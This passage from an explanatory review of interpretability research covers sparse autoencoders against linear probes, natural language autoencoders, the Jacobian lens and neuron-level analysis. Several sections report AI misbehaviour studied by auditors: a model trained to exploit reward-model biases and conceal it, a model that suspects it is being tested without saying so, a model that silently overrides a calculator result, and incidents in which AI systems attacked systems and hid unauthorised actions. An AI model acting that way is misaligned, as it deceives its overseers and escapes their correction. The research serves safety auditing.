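Here V is the fixed connection from latent i to latent j, and aᵢ and aⱼ are their values. If the latents are never active together, the adjusted connection is zero, however large V is. The adjustment made one latent's strongest connections much easier to interpret. But the formula also gives zero if latent i always prevents latent j from activating, so it hides the connections that suppress other latents most effectively.

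In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson identified specific interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder and calculated the roughly 331 million connections between tokens, positions, latents and outputs.

When the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the token "IN" should be followed by "E". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output, though the other paths in the model usually outweigh it.

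The researchers estimated how much removing each connection would change the model's output. Removing the 70% with the smallest estimated effects raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Choosing which connections to remove by size worked much worse, because large connections can be useless and small ones important. A connection's size is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it, and this also holds for the fixed connections of single-layer transcoders.

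Removing interference weights still left a complex model. Keeping 15% of the connections leaves about 50 million, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Almost half the connections in a random sample reduced the loss on average, so a better filter could not remove many more without removing useful ones. Turner and colleagues suspect that the choice of units is the problem, and that describing the same model in units other than individual tokens and transcoder latents might require far fewer connections.

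## Usefulness against simpler methods, and why laboratories cut back

How faithfully a dictionary describes a model does not determine whether it is more useful than simpler methods, so researchers have compared SAEs with those methods on the same tasks. SAEs lost most of these comparisons when the researchers knew in advance what they were looking for, but did better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Google DeepMind cut back its SAE research in 2025, partly because of such poor results. Anthropic changed its priorities in 2026, as safety work on current models became more urgent.

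### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs could help detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. They chose this task because they thought SAEs might have an advantage on it. A linear probe uses every coordinate of an activation, so it can learn accidental patterns in its training data that do not hold elsewhere. A classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less prone to this, and so should work better on new kinds of prompts.

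The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a collection for testing safeguards, with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks to harmful requests. Jailbreaks are texts meant to get past a model's refusals. The researchers also turned harmful-looking text into innocent requests, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The training set had 4,046 examples. Another 3,850 examples came from different collections and included jailbreaks and innocent tasks absent from the training data, such as listing synonyms for a prompt's key words.

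All the classifiers used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The researchers scored them by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on prompts like those in training and 0.999 on the new kinds.

The best single latent could not fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 latents fitted it and did well on held-out prompts of the same kind. But it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on new kinds of prompts, which was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

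They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction, to see whether the SAE had kept the relevant information at all. These probes scored lower than probes on the original activations by the following amounts:

| SAE | Training prompts | Held-out prompts of the same kind | New kinds of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

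The SAE's reconstruction lost almost nothing on familiar prompts. The loss appeared only on new kinds of prompts, so testing on familiar ones alone would not have revealed it.

The original SAEs were at a disadvantage because Google had trained them on web text formatted as user prompts rather than real conversations with the model. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed about half the gap between the latent-based classifiers and the linear probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about as well as fine-tuning, so the remaining gap probably has another cause.

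Smith and colleagues considered several explanations for why classifiers using SAE latents did poorly at detecting harmful intent. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of latents for it. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. It may also have latents for accidental patterns, which a classifier can use as easily as the right ones. They guessed that a mixture of these was responsible.

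Feature absorption is one way in which an SAE could learn the concepts badly. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for harmful intent and one each for fraud, weapons and poison, and all four are zero on harmless prompts. If the SAE has absorbed harmful intent into the three topics, its latents have these directions:

| Latent | Harmful intent | Fraud | Weapons | Poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
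| Harmful fraud request | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful weapons request | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful poison request | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the training data contains only fraud and weapons, a classifier that uses the first two latents classifies the training data perfectly but gives a request about poison a score of zero. The smallest linear probe that gives both training topics a score of 1 has weights of ⅔, ⅓, ⅓ and 0. It gives the poison request a score of ⅔ because it uses the coordinate that all three requests share.

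The scores overstate the linear probe's advantage, because the probe benefited from the researchers' use of SAEs to find and remove accidental patterns from the training data. Any other method could also barely improve on the probe's score of 0.999. The result shows that an SAE was unnecessary for this task, but it is weaker evidence about tasks on which linear probes struggle.

### Other tests of detection

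*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni and others, compares methods more broadly, across a wide variety of classification datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, classifiers built on latents rarely did better than simpler methods. The exceptions were cases with many wrong training labels, possibly cases with little training data, and simple datasets for which the SAE had a single highly relevant latent. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also found that linear probes beat SAE-based ones at detecting deceptive behaviour.

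Some studies have favoured SAEs, but the result can depend on which tokens each method uses. Suppose a long prompt mentions a dangerous pathogen once, near the beginning. A classifier that takes each latent's maximum over the whole prompt will detect the mention, while a linear probe that uses only the last token may not. Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology, and attributed it to taking such maximums.

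Kantamneni and others therefore let the simpler method draw on multiple tokens too, using probes that learn which tokens to attend to. This reduced the SAEs' apparent advantage. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that another study with positive results had compared SAE classifiers with baselines that used only the last token. They do not think this settles the disagreement, because both studies examined ways of combining tokens and differed in other respects. It is still a good reason to distrust results in which SAEs outperform only a last-token probe.

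A linear probe also has the practical advantage of needing only labelled examples and very little computation. Training an SAE takes far more computation, which may be worthwhile if one dictionary serves many purposes, but a developer who wants to monitor for one known kind of misuse has little reason to start with an SAE.

### Steering towards a known goal

SAEs have also done poorly at steering. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and others, tests how well different methods make a Gemma 2 model bring a given concept into its answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive. The benchmark takes its concepts from latents' automated labels, which are a poor guide to what a latent does when a researcher turns it up, as Anthropic's two latents for green showed. Choosing latents more carefully might therefore narrow the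 gap.

Prompting is not always a fair alternative, since a user can override a prompt. CLaS-Bench, a benchmark for controlling the language in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers, compares SAEs with another method that edits activations. This method, difference in means, takes the average activation on text in the target language and subtracts the average on other text:

v = average(h, target language) − average(h, other languages)

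The difference-in-means method computes the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of text, then steers the model by adding a multiple of that difference to its activations. The SAE version uses the average values of the latents instead. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the ordinary method scored 84.5 and the SAE version 42.3 on a measure that combines using the right language with giving a relevant answer.

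The two scores come from different layers, 20 for the ordinary method and 25 for the SAE. The benchmark's creators selected the best setting for each method, but they did not have the same layers available for both. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the ordinary method was better as a complete procedure, but that the comparison cannot show how much of the 42.2-point gap comes from using an SAE.

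There is still a general reason to expect an SAE to lose here. An activation is the SAE's reconstruction plus an error, h = b + Dz + e. If we take the difference in means of both sides, the constant b cancels:

v = D · (difference in average z) + (difference in average e)

The first term is the direction that an SAE gives when a researcher uses all its latents. The second is the part of the difference between the languages that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The SAE can improve on v only if leaving something out helps, for example when the researcher keeps the latents for the target language and drops those for topics that happened to be common in the sample. This requires choosing the right latents, a step that the difference in means doesn't need.

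Smith and colleagues also cite a negative result for SAEs on unlearning dangerous knowledge, though they see more promise in unlearning for image-generating models. Most of the few successes against properly built alternatives involved narrow tasks with simple concepts, such as whether text is a regular expression, a pattern that programs use to search text.

### Looking for something unexpected

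All of these comparisons start with a concept that someone has already named and usually labelled. In 2025 Kenny Peng and others argued that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. A linear probe needs examples of the concept it is meant to find, whereas an SAE produces thousands of candidate concepts without them.

DeepMind's researchers found a flaw in their own data when they looked for sparse autoencoder latents that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. One of the best latents responded to question marks. The harmless prompts, from Alpaca, included questions, but every harmful prompt was an instruction, so a classifier could score well by detecting questions. The two datasets also differed in formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues removed these differences, and wrote that with only linear probes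 they might never have noticed the problem without reading through the data.

Kantamneni and others found a similar fault in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. So many of the official labels were wrong that a single latent predicted grammaticality about as accurately as they did.

The same approach can generate hypotheses about any labelled collection of text. For example, a researcher with headlines and their click counts can find the latents that best predict clicks, ask a language model to describe them, and test each description on new headlines. Smith and colleagues list this among the promising uses of SAEs, and Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that a reusable set of latents can support exploration beyond a predefined task.

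Finding what differs between two sets of texts requires less of an SAE than explaining a model does. The latents need not be ones the model computes with, and a researcher can check the answer by reading the texts. An SAE for a small open model can even be used to analyze data intended for a larger one.

But simpler methods can make some of the same discoveries. Kantamneni and others ran an ordinary linear probe over a large amount of general text, read the passages on which it scored highest, and found the spurious patterns without an SAE. For example, if a probe for harmful requests scores highest on passages without question marks, a reader can spot the accidental pattern. The evidence from datasets therefore shows that SAEs are convenient for this work, but not that they are necessary.

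Auditing a model for an unknown problem is a harder test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden aim. Anthropic researchers had trained it on invented documents about a fictional study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One such bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. The auditor has to discover that the model knows about the biases and is exploiting them.

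In an earlier experiment by Bricken and others, AI agents succeeded at this with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained without those documents. The successful SAE may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate tool for finding incriminating documents. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model can't be sure the SAE's training data includes the right documents, so this result weakens the case for using SAEs in this kind of audit, which is supposed to suit them.

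The distinction between known and unknown concepts is still useful because it explains how SAEs can perform worse than probes in one study and also help researchers notice a flaw in that study's data. It doesn't establish that SAEs are the best method of discovery, and they have had a direct competitor since 2026.

### Google DeepMind's decision

DeepMind's team announced in March 2025 that it would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that the harmful-intent results were disheartening but did not justify the change on their own. They gave more weight to the pattern across studies of probing, steering and unlearning. Any one failure might mean only that the task suited SAEs badly, but if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks on which they beat the alternatives.

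The team also saw flaws in the method itself. Weak activations were often uninterpretable, absorption distorted latents, and it was unclear whether a model has a set of true concepts for an SAE to find. The researchers doubted that anyone could fix all of these problems. They were also pessimistic about transcoders and crosscoders, and speculated that the field had invested too much in all these methods in the hope that SAEs would transform interpretability.

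They expected SAEs to remain useful in some situations, especially for investigating puzzling failures in a model. They did not say that others should stop working on SAEs, and they did not rule out returning to the subject. They conceded that it is very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that better training would fix. Matryoshka SAEs gave them some optimism, because a fairly small change to the loss had greatly reduced absorption. They recommended that researchers who continued should study what holds SAEs back on practical tasks, or find ways to train adequate SAEs with much less compute, rather than pursue further small gains in reconstruction.

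The team planned to work instead on model diffing, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. By December 2025 it described the change more broadly in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and seven co-authors. Over the past year, it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help the development of artificial general intelligence go well. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends measuring progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for important safety problems but can be tested on today's models.

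Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 in the same month. Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy worked on the release and also co-wrote the March report and the December statement. The release is consistent with the team's earlier comment that SAEs would stay in its toolkit, and its size shows that the team had deprioritised SAEs without abandoning them.

### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE outputs a list of latents that someone still has to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs and attribution graphs have taught the company a great deal but "don't speak for themselves". The paper presents an alternative that produces ordinary text instead.

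A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation h and writes a description z of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, ĥ(z). Training minimises the usual squared error:

L = ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The reconstructor can learn from this error by ordinary gradient descent. Choosing words is a series of discrete steps with no gradient, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning instead. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to a better reconstruction more likely.

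Starting from plain copies produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text. After this, the descriptions accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60–80%.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true, so the two models could have learned a code in which word order, for example, carried information that a reader would miss. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

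In one investigation, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They would probably not have thought to train a probe to detect whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker.

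The main weakness of NLAs is that they invent details. Their descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model has just read, and the rate of such claims did not fall during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description might name a chronicle the passage never mentions. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for claims about what the model was thinking, which is usually what they want to know.

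To compare an NLA directly with an SAE, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the hidden aim. They trained both at the same layer on generic text that excluded the invented documents. AI agents then investigated the model with different sets of tools. Agents with the NLA could identify the root cause even without access to the model's training data. The SAE did not reliably improve the success rate in any setting. It had latents for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that the model was exploiting known faults in reward models.

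The comparison was not quite equal, however, because the NLA began as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on the invented documents, while the SAE had to learn its latents from text with no mention of them. An auditor could also start an NLA from a copy of a real model, so the advantage is legitimate, but the result does not purely compare sentences with latents. The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers used a layer where earlier work had found a latent for reward-model bias, and NLAs at a later layer produced no mention of reward models. Agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training did well without an NLA and gained nothing from having one.

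NLAs also require a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or about 576 processor-hours. The verbaliser then generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer conversations. An SAE needs only a matrix multiplication and a threshold for each token. It also shows which direction in the activation produced a given result, whereas the verbaliser is a black box that might infer things the activation does not contain.

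NLA descriptions and attribution graphs can be used together. When a calculator returned the wrong answer, 492, Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and was relying on that. An attribution graph supported this explanation, since a latent for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

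### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a way to get words out of an activation with less compute. It averages Jacobians, the matrices used earlier to test transcoders, over many token positions to produce one linear map per layer. Applying the map to an activation gives a list of words for the concepts the model represents there.

Anthropic used the lens to identify what it calls the J-space, a set of representations that the model can use for many purposes. Once "France" is active there, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities. Fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts mostly do not depend on the J-space, so studying them would require a method other than the lens.

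Averaging creates a problem when some positions give very noisy gradients. Suppose the effect of an activation on the word "France" is 2 at three positions and −10 at a fourth. The average is −1, so the activation would count as evidence against "France". In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice the weights mostly discard the bad groups. In the example, dropping the fourth position brings the average back to 2.

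The J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions of the lens. Anthropic's note does not test it against SAEs, so the results do not show which would be more useful in an audit. The lens does not require training a dictionary or labelling latents, but it can express an activation only through words in the model's vocabulary. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also applies the lens to individual neurons.

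### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the team's former focus as a long-term effort to understand networks fully, by decomposing a model into interpretable components and describing how these interact to produce its behaviour. The team tried to find the components mainly with sparse dictionaries, and to describe their interactions mainly with attribution graphs.

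The team now gives more weight to research that should affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, but at different levels of abstraction than before.

One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning may become less reliable for catching problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the thinking happens only in the activations, monitors will have to examine the activations.

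The other pressure comes from incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation influenced its decision. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability, and the team has worked hard to answer them.

Both are reasons to want results sooner, not evidence that sparse dictionaries fail, so Anthropic's change differs from DeepMind's, which followed a series of disappointing tests. The limits of the older methods probably still played some part. Ameisen, Lindsey and others had found attribution graphs satisfying on only about a quarter of prompts, and someone investigating an incident can't switch to a different one where the method works.

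Under the new priorities, different tools suit different tasks. NLAs are well suited to finding unspoken thoughts in a single conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, sampling 50 tokens from each transcript. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the suspicion never appeared in the model's written output. But they could not run an NLA on every token a model produces during training. Monitoring on that scale needs a method that takes as little compute as a linear probe or an SAE. In June 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme still described SAEs as "a valuable tool".

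## Interpreting neurons directly, without a learned dictionary

Researchers must train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), natural language autoencoder or probe before using it, and what it learns may differ from what the model does. A model's own neurons need no extra training. They also leave no reconstruction error, because an MLP layer's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, plus a constant in some models. Researchers turned away from neurons because so many seemed polysemantic. Some then tried to train models with more interpretable neurons, while others argued in 2025 and 2026 that the neurons of ordinary language models are already interpretable.

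### Sparse activations

Elhage and colleagues suggested preventing superposition by training a model to keep few neurons active at once. Bricken and colleagues tried this before settling on SAEs. They expected such a model to predict text much worse than an ordinary one, but thought it would still be very useful for research if each neuron had one meaning.

The neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time. In the earlier example with four equally likely situations, A to D, a neuron that fires for A and B gives a lower loss than one that fires for A alone. Adding neurons does not remove this advantage, because the same comparison applies to each neuron in the cases where it fires. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not produce language models in which every neuron has a single meaning.

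Their argument depends on cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on. Under squared error, the two kinds of neuron do equally well. If the neuron fires for A only, the model is exactly right on A. Otherwise it predicts (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which has a squared error of ⅔, so the average is ¾ × ⅔ = ½. If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, for an error of ¼ + ¼ = ½. SAEs normally train on squared error, so Bricken and colleagues thought that sparsity could work in a dictionary even though it had failed in the language model. This reasoning does not cover end-to-end SAEs, which train on the model's predictions.

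The sparse model that Korznikov and colleagues trained on children's stories is a partial exception, since most of its neurons are easy to interpret. But such stories probably involve far fewer features than general text.

### Meaning in the strength of an activation

In Anthropic's January 2024 notes, Brian Chen and Chris Olah described two more ways a sparse model can give one neuron several meanings. A one-layer model trained for sparse activations had a neuron that responded to "it's", "and/" and phrases such as "many of". No other active neuron distinguished these cases, but the model made sensible predictions for each by combining the neuron's output with other information in the residual stream. An analyst who looked only at neurons would not see how it did this.

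Chen and Olah then trained a model in which the MLP output replaced the residual stream, so all the information had to pass through the neurons. This made the model much worse, and the neurons were still polysemantic. One fired weakly on personal pronouns, where the model predicted words like "was" and "said", and strongly on the "m" in "diplomacy", where the model predicted "acy".

A simple example shows how this can work. Suppose that exactly one of three features is present, and that a single neuron has the value x = 1 for feature A, 2 for B and 3 for C. The output layer can give the three possible answers the scores x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8:

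| Feature present | x | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 72% |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 58% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 72% |

Each score is a straight line in x. A's score is highest when x is below 1.5, B's when x is between 1.5 and 2.5, and C's when x is above 2.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would make the right answer almost certain.

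This violates the linear assumption that a larger value means more of the same feature. The neuron's top examples would also show only feature C. Chen and Olah expected such a code to be harder to untangle than superposition. Because of these experiments, Anthropic gave sparse-activation training a lower priority.

Large language models can also respond to a direction's strength in this way. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that produces four different behaviours when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. These vectors were found by training, so they show what a model can do with a direction but not how it normally stores information.

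### Sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and others at OpenAI made the connections sparse instead of the activations. They trained small models with most weights held at zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. This makes it practical to follow a computation from neuron to neuron. It may also help make single coordinates of the residual stream meaningful, since rotating the stream would make many of the zero weights nonzero.

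Making the weights sparser makes a model less capable. Larger models offer a better trade-off, but Gao and others had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Current language models have billions, so the method produces models for research rather than replacements for the ones people use.

Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced a tool for browsing a weight-sparse transformer that OpenAI had trained on Python code. One neuron activates most positively on the keyword "for" and most negatively on the function "sorted", so its positive and negative activations need separate labels. They warned that the release was not yet fully validated.

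Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim are using the same model to interpret individual weights. They set a weight to zero, measure how much the model's predictions change on many samples of code, and study the samples with the largest changes. They aim to write a short program that predicts when the weight matters, which is a stricter test of an interpretation than finding a plausible label.

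### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues worked with an ordinary model, Llama 3.1 8B, and asked how many neurons it takes to explain a behaviour. Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher score than "is". They picked a set of units, the circuit, set all others to their average values, and measured how much of the score difference m remained:

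faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

Here m_none is the difference when every unit is at its average. If m is 4 in the full model, 0 with every unit at its average, and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula, but with the circuit's units set to their averages and all others intact. It should be close to zero, because a high value would mean that the circuit left out units that can do the same job.

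Earlier studies had found neurons much less efficient than SAE latents on such tests. Arora and colleagues traced this to two choices in those studies. The first was to use the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which are mixtures of neurons. Switching to the hidden neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was to select units by averaging gradients over several steps between two inputs, a method that is noisy in deep models.

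Arora and colleagues replaced it with a method called RelP. It freezes the attention weights, the normalisation and part of each neuron's nonlinear function at their values on the input, then scores each neuron by

(value on the original input − value on the altered input) × gradient

The altered input might be "The parent" instead of "The parents". With this method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the SAEs trained on MLP outputs. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the result. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, so a better dictionary might outperform the neurons.

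The study also repeated Anthropic's Dallas example on the chat version of Llama. RelP picked out 257 neurons, and the researchers selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in Anthropic's graph, including Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name other states' capitals. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

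This is good evidence that some neurons have a causal role people can interpret, but it doesn't show that neurons do as well as a cross-layer transcoder, because Anthropic studied a different model. The diagram also shows only 23 of the 257 neurons. On subject-verb agreement, a circuit built by selecting connections needed about 100,000 of them to reach 80% faithfulness. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

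### The case that most neurons are already clean

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped produce. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in showing that models can be understood. That interest does not depend on neurons in particular, however, and Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3* had described SAEs as the most successful approach of their kind so far.

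Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of a neuron separately and calls them poles. Most recent language models use gated neurons, for which the distinction matters:

activation = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the first factor is large only when the residual stream vector h matches the gate direction g. The second factor can have either sign, so one neuron can respond to two different things with opposite signs.

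In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Most apparent mixtures come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually starts responding to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

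Cammarata also reinterprets a well-known example from the vision model InceptionV1. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into several dog neurons, which they interpreted as a way of storing the car for later layers. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. In a retrained version with a newer architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, but did not combine unrelated things. This fits poorly with superposition, which should increase when a network has too few neurons. However, the evidence comes from one image classifier, and language models have far more to store.

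Older networks may be harder to interpret. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that principal components explain the early image model AlexNet more completely and clearly than its neurons do. This fits Cammarata's view that architecture caused much of the difficulty, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

### Testing neurons in a recent model

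The quantitative evidence comes from a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its MLP layers consist of many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. At every layer, Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

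They next traced which earlier components activate a neuron and how later ones use its output, and grouped its activations by role. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A language model used the description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
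- A language model estimated the neuron's value on each token where it was strongly active. Substituting these values for the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that the test allowed it to repair.
- A language model wrote new text to activate the neuron. This text produced stronger activations than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The last test is convincing evidence that the descriptions capture a real cause of strong activation, because the writer could not succeed by recognising familiar examples. It does not show that the descriptions cover everything that activates the neuron, and Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons are polysemantic.

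Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, instead used the Jacobian lens to read what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description, based on the text that activates it, doesn't include the name. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

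They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that their meaning stayed roughly the same in most of those layers. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable.

### What counts as one job

These studies judge neurons by different standards. The "John" neuron has two unrelated jobs when judged by the text that activates it, but only one when judged by its output. Tigges and colleagues group activations mainly by their role in the computation, and only secondarily by how similar the texts are. Bricken and colleagues had a rater look for a common theme in the activating text, among other things. Their median score of 0 and Cammarata's 90% therefore measure different things, and part of the gap comes from the different definitions.

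Judging neurons by their outputs helps researchers understand what a neuron does, but it can be inadequate for flagging conversations. An analyst who sees that the "John" neuron is active still has to find out whether the conversation is about passwords or the Bible.

Even with one standard, the count depends on how the rater separates one job from several. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weak activations include other voyages and steam engines. A rater could call this one job with offshoots or several jobs. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure changes with such choices and is only a rough guide. The critic inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, plans a labelling study to test the figure.

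### Strong activations and easy comparisons

The case for neurons relies heavily on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions work best in those ranges. Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if the model barely uses them, and the ablation test was meant to show this. But SAE latents are also easier to interpret when strongly active, so a fair comparison would ignore their weak activations too.

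inneratom-ai questions how far the ablation result extends. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that is active on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting its neurons, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. If the rule instead ranks all the neurons together, the model needs 12% to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

The critic then measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within that limit. Larger models in each of the four families without experts needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number:

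| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer. The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 typically use at most about 150 latents per token. But dictionaries lose accuracy in exchange for this sparsity. Replacing every MLP layer of GPT-2 small with transcoders raised its loss by 18%, compared with 2.9% for the neurons here. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a description in terms of neurons is more accurate and has many more parts.

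The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert processes only the tokens that the router sends it, which may already be similar to one another. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective on those groups. It is unknown whether this applies to the model that Tigges and colleagues used, because its routing depends much less on token identity.

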